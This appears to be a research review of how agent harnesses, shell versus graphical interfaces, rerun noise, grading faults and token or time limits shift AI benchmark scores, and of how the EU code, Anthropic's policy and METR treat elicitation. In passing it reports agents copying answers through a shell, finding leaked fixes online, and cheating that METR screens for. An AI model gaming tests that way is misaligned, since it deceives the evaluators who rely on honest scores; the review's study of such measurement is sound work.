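Given these shares, a model that passed every terminal-only and scriptable task but nothing else would score about 45%. Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, which requires passing at least 70% of the remaining tasks, so it must have been able to do a good deal of work through the screen. These figures are estimates, because the XLANG team keeps revising the tasks and Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of them.

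The original tasks are also short, typically taking a person about two minutes. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks with a median length of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a tutorial, reading untidy receipts, checking bank and email records, and reacting to a message that arrives halfway through. In the June 2026 tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result, completing 20.6% of the tasks within 500 steps, while GPT-5.5 completed about 13%.

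The XLANG team attributes most of these failures to agents forgetting constraints, missing new information, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping their final checks, rather than to clicking. A shell would not obviously fix any of these problems, but it might save steps. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds a shell to the graphical controls for OSWorld 2.0, whereas the main official baselines typically use graphical actions alone.

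### Agents that choose between the two

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that can combine clicks and commands in a single batch of actions. The report's rationale is that an agent can reach almost every application through the screen, while commands are quicker for files, settings and repetitive changes.

Agents that can use both commands and the screen seem to choose between them according to the task. *HybridCUA* (2026) reports that its agent used commands for 84% of its steps on OSWorld's operating-system tasks and the screen for 74% of its steps in the Chrome browser. On an essay-formatting task, it set the font size and line spacing with a script and used the screen to deal with the open window. In *Programming with Pixels*, agents with both options wrote simple functions entirely through the file tools and changed the editor's settings entirely through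 the screen.

*PhoneHarness* (2026) suggests that tasks requiring the screen remain difficult. Its mixed agent passed 97.0% of phone tasks that either interface could complete, but 67.6% of tasks that mainly required the screen. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how much commands helped.

*CUA-Universe* (2026) uses a better design for that purpose. It runs the same 244 OSWorld tasks with the screen alone and with the screen plus commands, then counts how many more tasks the agent solves with commands. However, it leaves out the operating-system tasks, where commands appear to be most useful based on HybridCUA's figures, so it may understate the benefit of a shell on the full benchmark.

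The grading also has to work for both interfaces, because an agent that mixes them can do a job correctly and still fail a check written for only one. Some OSWorld checks search the terminal's history for evidence, so the Qwen team records the agent's commands there so that they count. Gu and colleagues had to exclude another phone benchmark because its grader reads the structure of the screen, which an agent using only commands may never change.

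### Skills that only one interface tests

A graphical test can include tasks that can't be done with commands. Gu and colleagues tried to write a command-line solution for every task in the two standard phone benchmarks, and succeeded for 103 of 116 tasks in one and 101 of 117 in the other. The remaining tasks included copying figures from a photographed receipt, drawing freehand, recording audio, and reading a shopping-cart total that the app shows only on its own screen. The desktop equivalents are working on visual layout and using software that has no API. A model's shell score provides almost no evidence of whether it can do such work.

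A shell test measures how well a model can write a program to replace repetitive work, such as applying the same rule to thousands of records. It can also involve information that ordinary screens don't show, such as a phone's notification logs and background processes. A graphical agent without a terminal would use up most budgets clicking through the records one by one, and could not see the hidden information.

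A low score through one interface, like a low score with one tool catalogue, is weak evidence that a model lacks the underlying skill. Programming with Pixels showed this with simple coding tasks. When a test allows both clicking and scripting, a tester has to read the trajectories to find out which the model used.

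## Telling an interface effect from noise and faulty setups

A trajectory shows how a model did a task once, but not whether the gap between two scores would recur. Some studies that move the same model between whole harnesses report gaps of more than 20 points, while others report almost none. These studies can't isolate the effect of the tools, but they show how far a change of software can move a score.

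The largest gaps come from two benchmarks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 out of 100 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, another open-source harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran three models in seven harnesses on 350 real software issues. Qwen 3.6-flash solved 62.8% of them in the Hermes Agent harness and 38.5% in GenericAgent.

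Other comparisons came out nearly level. In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared its own general-purpose harnesses with Claude Code and Codex. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that the model completes half the time. It then bootstraps the result, redrawing the tasks at random many times to see how much the result depends on the particular tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in METR's basic loop in 50.7% of these samples, so neither had a clear advantage. GPT-5 had a longer horizon in Codex than in METR's harness in only 14.5% of samples.

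*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits every guest. The average scores of its five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared AI companies' own harnesses with a general one called deepagents on 80 programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, and GPT-5.5 scored 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents.

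### Typical gaps and worst cases

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing one study's average with another's worst case. The table gives the same three figures for each of the three largest studies, calculated from their published scores where necessary.

| Study | Best minus worst harness, averaged over models | Median gap within a model | Largest gap within a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues | 2.4 | 6.2 | 17.9 |
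| Yao and colleagues | 7.2 | 7.0 | 39.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 14.9 | 10.2 | 24.3 |

The typical gap between harnesses for the same model is almost the same in ShellBench and Harness-Bench, although it would be easy to cite them for opposite conclusions about how much harnesses matter. ShellBench's harness averages are close together partly because different harnesses suit different models. Muse Wonder Full scored 38.1% in Claude Code and 56.0% in Pi, a simpler harness, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code.

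Koc and colleagues also report that the model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the harness for 0.4%. Those shares depend on which models they included. Their models' average scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%, which leaves only a small share of the variation for anything else to explain. Among the five best models, the harness accounts for 16.5% and the median gap is 9.9 points. Several members of the team maintain OpenClaw, the harness with the highest average, but it led Pi by only a hundredth of a point.

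A few harnesses produce most of the worst results. In Harness-Bench, Qwen3.8-27B's scores were within 6.8 points of each other in five of the seven harnesses, but far lower in Goose and Nanobot. In Claw-SWE-Bench, GenericAgent and a modified version of it were the two weakest harnesses for every model. Without them, the gaps between harnesses for the three models shrink from 10.2, 24.3 and 10.2 points to 4.4, 10.3 and 5.6.

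The gap between best and worst also grows with the number of harnesses, even if they are all equally good. By chance alone, the best and worst of five equal harnesses will be about 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and of seven, about 2.7. On ShellBench, where each score averages three attempts per task and effort level, chance would produce a gap of roughly 3 points. It therefore can't account for the typical gap of 6.2 points, but a reported gap of 3 points between the best and worst of five harnesses would be very little evidence that they differ.

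For the same reason, a confidence interval for a best-minus-worst gap can never include zero, so an interval that excludes zero doesn't show a real difference. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) reports such intervals for three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing and several steps of reasoning. Claude Opus had a gap of 12.6 points on the easiest questions, with an interval from 3.8 to 22.6. When flagged attempts were excluded, the gap was 2.9 points, and the best and worst harnesses were different ones.

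### Running the same harness again

Most of these studies lack a simple control, which is to run the same model in the same harness more than once. Scores differ between those runs too, so a study needs to check whether changing the harness affects scores more than rerunning the same setup does. Liu and Han tested this in October 2026 with seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode.

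They used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified: the 45 hard tasks from their tests of Claude Opus 5 and 447 others. All seven models attempted the hard tasks, and four also attempted the others. Each number in the table comes from one run, so a cell with several numbers includes reruns.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard tasks solved, out of 45** | | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
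| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
| **Pass rate on the 447 other tasks** | | | |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
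| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |

No harness was best for every model. On the hard tasks, each harness came first for two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for the seventh. On the other tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points over the four models (90% interval −0.9 to +1.2), although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Both Qwen models did better in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5 did better in Claude Code, by at most 2 points.

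The most informative measure is the flip rate, the share of tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. On the hard tasks, changing the harness flipped as many tasks as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model flipped twice as many. Liu and Han also compared which files the agents edited, using a score that is 1 when two runs edited exactly the same files and 0 when they had none in common.

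| What changed between two runs | Median flip rate | Overlap in edited files |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% | 0.80 |
| The harness | 13% | 0.79 |
| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

If a harness made particular tasks easier, it should outperform the other harness on those tasks again in a second run. Liu and Han checked this with the two Qwen models. In 12 cases, one harness in a pair succeeded and the other failed on the same task in each of the two runs. The same harness succeeded both times in 5 of these cases, and the other harness succeeded the second time in 7, about what chance would produce.

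A team that runs each harness only once could publish a harness effect that is no longer significant when a second run is added. On the 447 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first runs in the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second runs, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

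The results were similar on 400 spreadsheet tasks and 150 data-analysis questions, although Liu and Han tested only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on these. On the spreadsheet tasks, any difference between harnesses was probably under 2 points. On the data-analysis questions, Claude Code scored highest in the first run and lowest in the second.

All three harnesses give the model a shell. The near ties therefore show that once a model has a shell, the choice between these three usually matters little for code repair. They don't contradict the large losses that Mak and colleagues found when agents had only typed tools, or the gaps between graphical control and commands.

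### How many tasks a comparison needs

The flip rate also determines how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose two harnesses each attempt the same n tasks once. Let b be the number of tasks that only the first harness passes and c the number that only the second passes. Then

difference in pass rate = (b − c) / n

flip rate f = (b + c) / n.

Tasks with the same outcome in both runs cancel out. If the harnesses are equally good, each flip is like a coin toss, so b − c has a standard deviation of about √(fn). Dividing by n gives the standard error of the difference:

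SE ≈ √(f / n).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. With 445 tasks and a flip rate of 13%, the standard error is 1.7 points and the smallest detectable difference is about 4.8 points. Liu and Han get 5.2 points from a more exact calculation with a slightly higher flip rate. Turning the formula round gives the number of tasks a test needs:

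| True difference | Tasks needed if 13% flip | Tasks needed if 7% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 100 | 55 |
| 5 points | 410 | 220 |
| 3 points | 1,130 | 610 |
| 2 points | 2,550 | 1,370 |

The formula is an approximation that fails when there are so few flips. With 45 tasks it gives about 15 points, but a difference can't be larger than the flip rate of 13%. Two runs on 45 tasks disagree on about six of them. If all six favour one harness, the exact test gives p = 0.03, but if there are only five disagreements and all favour one harness, it gives p = 0.06. Liu and Han calculate that at this rate of disagreement, no difference on 45 tasks has an 80% chance of being detected, and that a test would miss even the largest possible difference, 13 points, about half the time.

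Running every task k times in each harness reduces the standard error for those tasks to about √(f / kn). With 445 tasks, three runs in each harness could detect a difference of about 2.8 points. But more runs don't make the tasks more representative of other work.

Many published gaps look less convincing after this calculation. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark, by 26.7 percentage points. The comparison used 15 tasks with one attempt each, so the gap was four tasks. Even if the harnesses disagreed only on those four tasks, and always in the same direction, the exact test would give p = 0.125.

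The same calculation applies to findings of no difference. In Arjmandi's test, the difference for Opus 4.8 was −1.25 points, but the 95% interval runs from −10.0 to +7.5, which is compatible with either no effect or a large one. Arjmandi deliberately included many tasks on which the two companies' agents had disagreed in a screening run, which tends to make the comparison noisier.

The average may also hide two opposite effects. Opus 4.8 did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's harness on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems. A test for a difference in effect between the two kinds of task gave p = 0.003. But Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and 19 problems are very few, so the pattern needs a new test before anyone relies on it.

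Leaderboards are weaker evidence because nobody assigned the models to harnesses or gave each team the same time to prepare. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which analyses entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard, reports a median spread of 15.6 points for models that appear with more than one harness. In the same data, repeat entries with the same model and nominally the same harness spread by a median of 5.4 points, and in one case by 23.2, because teams keep changing their software. The paper therefore treats these figures as associations rather than effects. Guo and colleagues found GPT-5 listed at 33.9% with mini-SWE-agent and 49.6% with Codex CLI on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard. This 15.7-point gap is too large to dismiss as ordinary rerun noise, but the entries can't show which part of the setup caused it.

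### Patches that would not apply and correct answers marked wrong

Some large gaps come from how the agent is connected to the benchmark, rather than from noise or how well the agent works. When Zheng and colleagues ran OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1, it solved 19.3% of the tasks with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 71.2% with a full one. Both figures are means of three runs on all 350 tasks.

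With the minimal connection, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format that lists each altered line with its position and surroundings. One wrong line number or a missing line break at the end can make a patch unusable, and 69.1% of these patches failed to apply. With the full connection, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch, which reduced such failures to under 1.5%. When a patch from the minimal connection did apply, it solved the task about 62% of the time, so most of the 52-point gap came from the format of the answer.

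CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce results from scientific papers using their code and data, shows both a harness effect and a grading fault. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's own agent, CORE-Agent, and 78% with Claude Code. After the team corrected grading errors, the Claude Code score rose to 95%.

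Changing the harness from CORE-Agent to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, a gain of 16 of 45 tasks, which is far more than reruns normally produce. Correcting the grading by hand then raised it to 95%, because the grader had penalized tiny rounding differences and rejected valid readings of vague questions. The team also removed one task that nobody could complete any more because its dataset had gone offline. These faults had mattered less when the best agents scored about 20%, since few got far enough to run into them. The leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a manually corrected score for the Claude Code run but not for the CORE-Agent runs, so the harnesses should be compared on their uncorrected scores.

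| Model on CORE-Bench, before grading fixes | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

The team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped older models and hindered newer ones. It has not tested either explanation. The gaps for the other three models are four to eight tasks and come from single runs, so they are much less certain than the gap for Opus 4.5.

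METR also ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and found no advantage over a basic loop. The 36-point gain therefore depends on the tasks, the harness Claude Code was compared with, or both. A tester who sees a large gain should look for faults in the weaker harness as well as strengths in the stronger one.

METR's scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. METR discovered this by reading transcripts of tasks on which Codex or Claude Code had done much worse than METR's own harnesses. Checking only these tasks could have biased the comparison, but only in favor of Codex and Claude Code, which still showed no clear advantage.

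Even a grader that works as designed can favour one harness over another. One ShellBench task asks for a restaurant and the names of the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but 331 failed only because they did not name the right files. With GPT-6.1 Sol, this happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When Koc and colleagues rescored all the tasks without the requirements to name sources and spot outdated information, Codex rose from fourth place to first. Their automated grader also added some noise. When it judged the same 40 submissions repeatedly, it gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

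Faults can also raise scores. In early runs with web access, 71% of Liu and Han's DeepSeek and Qwen attempts found the real fix on GitHub. Of those attempts, 96% passed, compared with 71% of the attempts that never used the network. Zheng and colleagues found the fixes in the history stored with some of their test code. After they removed that history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points. Such leaks favour whichever interface can reach them. In Mak and colleagues' trial runs, for example, agents used the shell to copy answers.

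### Cut-off responses, time limits and memory

Cut-off responses, rather than poor tools, explain part of OpenCode's weakest result in Liu and Han's experiment. With Qwen3.8-27B on the 447 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses. In 34 attempts, the model's response reached OpenCode's limit of about 32,000 tokens and stopped, often in the middle of its reasoning, and OpenCode did not prompt it to continue. All but one of those attempts failed. Claude Code had cut-off responses in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended with a cut-off response. When Liu and Han excluded every task on which either harness hit a limit or had a technical fault, OpenCode's deficit shrank by about half.

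They then tried two fixes. On 73 affected tasks, raising the limit to about 131,000 tokens increased OpenCode's successes from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the same prompt to continue that Claude Code uses, and reran 41 tasks that had failed after a cut-off or without any edit. OpenCode passed 63.4% of these attempts with the prompt and 58.5% with nothing changed. Anyone who reran the failed tasks only with the prompt would have credited it with successes that came from trying again.

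Time limits can matter just as much. Arjmandi stopped each attempt after 20 minutes and graded whatever code the agent had written by then. With Opus 4.8, 32 of 160 attempts in deepagents reached the limit, compared with one in Anthropic's harness, and 11 of those 32 had already produced a correct fix. If Arjmandi had counted every timeout as a failure, as one of the original planning documents specified, deepagents would have scored about 43% instead of 50%. That change alone would have put Anthropic's harness more than 5 points ahead instead of about one point behind.

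Resource shortages caused faults in the same study. Some agents crashed because their virtual machines ran out of memory, so Arjmandi gave the affected set-ups 8 gigabytes each. A full disk produced 85 grading errors, all of which disappeared on a second grading. Other runs failed because the account with the model's provider ran out of credit. A careless tester could have recorded any of these faults as a failure by the model. They would distort a comparison most if one harness needed more memory or time than the other.

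A small context window has a similar effect. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model only 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one harness. The version that shortened old tool results and reacted when the model got stuck solved 72 of 169 tasks, compared with 43 for the version that kept everything. This 17-point gap is a real harness effect, but it concerns context management under an unusually tight limit. Liu and Han saw less damage with a window of about 131,000 tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, 11 of Qwen3.8-27B's 45 attempts at the hard tasks overflowed the window, but only three of those tasks were solved in another harness.

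### The same score at a different price

Harnesses that produce similar scores can cost very different amounts. In Liu and Han's experiment, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, but 3.2 to 4.0 times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. For GLM, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the number solved. The simplest harness is not always the cheapest. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took an average of 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Each step resends the conversation, so mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens even though its instructions were the shortest.

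*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a wider range from running two models in three harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. That ratio is uncertain because the harnesses report tokens differently, and token counting can change such comparisons considerably. Arjmandi's first manuscript, for example, counted some tokens twice for deepagents and put the cost per solved task in deepagents at 2.6 times that in Anthropic's harness for Opus 4.8. The corrected estimate is between 1.3 and 1.6.

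Differences in token use affect capability scores when a test has a tight token budget. In the first run in each of the three harnesses, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed between 82.7% and 82.9% of the 447 tasks. Liu and Han then rescored those runs as if every attempt that wrote more than about 7,900 tokens had failed. The scores fell to 53.5% in Claude Code, 49.2% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. A regulator who saw only the rescored results might think that a shell makes the model much less capable, when it had only led the model to write more. The rescoring probably exaggerates the effect, since a model that knew its budget might have worked differently.

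A tester can check whether the token budget is limiting an agent's score by raising the budget. METR worried that Claude Code needed more tokens than METR's own harness, so it repeated the Opus 4.5 test with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million. The time horizon barely changed.

### Effects that depend on the model

Some effects remain after all these checks, and they can reverse between models. OpenCode was the worst harness for Qwen3.8-27B, but DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks with it in both runs, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. That is a 14-point lead (90% interval 7 to 23). On the 447 other tasks, DeepSeek's scores in the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart. The 14-point lead was the largest of many differences that Liu and Han examined on the hard tasks, so the true effect is probably smaller.

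The 39-point gap in Harness-Bench is partly a true interface effect. Goose has a shell and a tool for reading images, but no tool for reading text files. In 261 attempts that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen3.8-27B made 69 calls to tools that Goose did not have, 68 of them to a file-reading tool. Other models read the files through the shell. The smallest model in Fan and colleagues' experiment also tended to call missing tools.

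But these calls occurred on only 33 tasks, about 13% of those inspected, so they can't explain most of the gap. In several other cases, Qwen worked out what to do in Goose but never produced the required files. It made about half as many requests per task there as in OpenCode, so it seems to have stopped early. The size of the gap also depends on the scoring. Harness-Bench gives partial credit, but if only tasks completed in full are counted, Qwen scored 33.2% in OpenCode and 17.9% in Goose, a gap of 15 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination only once, but reruns are very unlikely to remove either gap.

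Zheng and colleagues' 24-point gap is also too large to be noise, since each score averages three runs on 350 tasks, but its cause is less clear. GenericAgent is designed to use few tokens and was much cheaper to run than Hermes Agent with all three models, so saving tokens may have made it fail some tasks. The two agents also differ in their tools, prompts and memory, and the experiment didn't vary these separately.

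For a new model in a properly working harness with a shell and a generous budget, the best guess is that switching to another such harness would change the score by a few points. But an autonomy test measures a single model, and that model could be an exception. Trying a second harness would reveal many such exceptions. A harness that suits most models may still not suit the next one. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored within 7 points of its best result in five of the Harness-Bench harnesses, but a tester who chose Goose would have recorded less than half of that best result.

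## What current thresholds and evaluators say about tools

A poor harness can halve a model's score, but the rules now in force largely leave the choice of harness to whoever runs the test. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires strong elicitation and lists tools only as an example of how to achieve it. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research without specifying a test interface. METR picks a harness separately for each model it measures.

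### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission, only this small group of providers needs the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). They can follow the code or show another way that they meet the Act's requirements. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), these requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, with Commission enforcement starting a year later.

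Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, which covers elicitation, as a duty to use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods". The methods must minimize under-elicitation, where a test misses something the model can do, and deception by the model during the test. They must also match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the provider expects customers to use it. Tools and scaffolding appear only as examples of suitable measures, along with more computation at test time, rate limits, fine-tuning and prompt engineering.

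A provider that tested an agent with no tools would have trouble defending the result under this rule. But the rule doesn't name an interface, and its requirements can imply different ones. Suppose a company sells an office assistant that can call only a fixed list of functions. Expected use suggests testing it with that list, but someone misusing the same model through an API could easily give it a shell, which roughly doubled Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate in Mak and colleagues' simulated company.

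The most sensible reading is that the provider has to meet all the requirements at once, so the result with the shell should count and a test with the function list alone would fall short. But a regulator could not tell from the function-list score that the shell does better without someone also running the shell version.

The meaning of "state-of-the-art" also changes over time. In early 2024 it could reasonably have meant SWE-agent's special commands, and now it could mean a bare shell. This means nobody has to rewrite the rule when models change, but two testers with different views of the state of the art can build different interfaces and both believe they have complied.

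Extra attempts and tokens can't make up for a missing tool. Future of Life Institute gives two examples of how developers have adapted computation at test time. One is a flexible token limit in cybersecurity tests. The other is a "pass@5" score in tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which counts a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

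pass@5 = 1 − (1 − p)⁵.

A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in five independent attempts (pass@5) 67% of the time. But if the interface lacks an operation that the task requires, both figures are zero. A tester could therefore put a lot of effort into elicitation and still miss the ability completely.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, includes a threshold for automated research and development, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research. A model can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

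The first is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The policy doesn't specify which tools the models would use. Presumably they would use whatever software Anthropic's staff could give them, which might be better than anything an outside tester has. The harness could also affect whether the models meet the cost condition, since Liu and Han found that the harness can triple the cost of a solved task.

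The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably results from automated research. Anthropic would have to observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

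Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year of progress multiplies a model's effective scale by g, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by g². In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, so g = 3 × 3 = 9, and a year at the doubled rate would bring an 81-fold increase. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

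This second condition doesn't require an agent to pass any test. The interface still matters indirectly, because researchers get more help from a model that works through good tools. Also, if testers judge aggregate capabilities from agent benchmarks, a better harness will look like progress in the models unless they hold the harness constant.

Anthropic revised this condition in July because it had "proven difficult to operationalize". One problem was what to do if AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI tools restored it to that rate, Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, even though half of the progress depended on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is supposed to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. This is a defensible definition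 of that risk, but a poor measure of how much research a model can do on its own.

In November, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, gives Anthropic's view that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The decision therefore didn't depend on a particular model's score through a particular interface.

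Outsiders have limited means of checking how much AI speeds up a company's research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had inside access to evidence on this question. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

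### Why Anthropic stopped specifying its tests

Anthropic's earlier policy specified details such as using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Its reasons were that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand.

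The argument for flexible methods has some merit, given how quickly SWE-agent's commands became outdated, but flexibility also leaves room for weak tests. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, including best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step). Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low, and it began tracking such gaps.

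Version 3.4 doesn't include the 2024 wording about adversaries or any other standard for elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Its regular Risk Reports must include the evaluations and results for each model they cover, but the policy doesn't require them to list the tools the model had.

The policy's threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, by contrast, includes the model's access in its definition. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could therefore meet the threshold inside an AI company but not in a customer-service product. That makes sense for a risk that depends on where a system works, but it doesn't determine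 which tools a tester should use to measure the capacity for autonomous action.

This wording can have influence beyond one company. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. A legislator who borrows a threshold from such a framework may have to add the missing test conditions.

### How METR chooses a harness

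According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, evaluators first study how a new model behaves on a small set of development tasks. They choose a harness, such as ReAct (a basic loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting), Triframe, Claude Code or Codex, and adjust it to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set, within a limit on tokens and time.

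Using separate tasks prevents a harness from scoring well only because the evaluators tuned it on the test questions. METR also looks for attempts that passed by cheating and checks whether the model had enough tokens. METR names these harnesses but doesn't list the tools each one gives the model, so another tester could not rebuild the interface from the description alone.

Tools also affect the estimate of how long a task is. METR estimates the length of most tasks by timing skilled people who complete them, generally with the same instructions and affordances (the actions and resources available to them) as the agents. If people had better tools than the agents, they would probably finish sooner, and the same task would count as shorter. Giving people and agents similar affordances makes the comparison fairer, but the result still depends on the tools, since a different set could change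 people's times and agents' success rates by different amounts.

In November 2025, METR published an unusually detailed account of how such choices affected one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's main estimate of the model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

| Version of the test | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's main harness | 2 h 42 min |
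| Without seven problematic tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| Counting cheating as success | 3 h 50 min |
| Codex harness, on a somewhat different task set | Under 1 h |

Changing the harness made the largest difference, a factor of at least 2.7. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different ways of working. The tasks differed, which makes the comparison less certain, but the result fits METR's later finding that Codex gave GPT-5 no advantage over METR's own harness. A developer's own product therefore does not necessarily get the most out of its model.

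METR found that the seven excluded tasks were ambiguous or assumed affordances that the agent lacked. Where affordances were missing, the agent failed because its interface was too limited. METR looked for these tasks only in failed runs, which it acknowledges biases the corrected figure upward. Excluding them also lengthened GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%, so its comparison with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max barely changed. Such a correction would affect a fixed threshold more than a ranking. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been below a three-hour threshold before the correction and above it afterwards.

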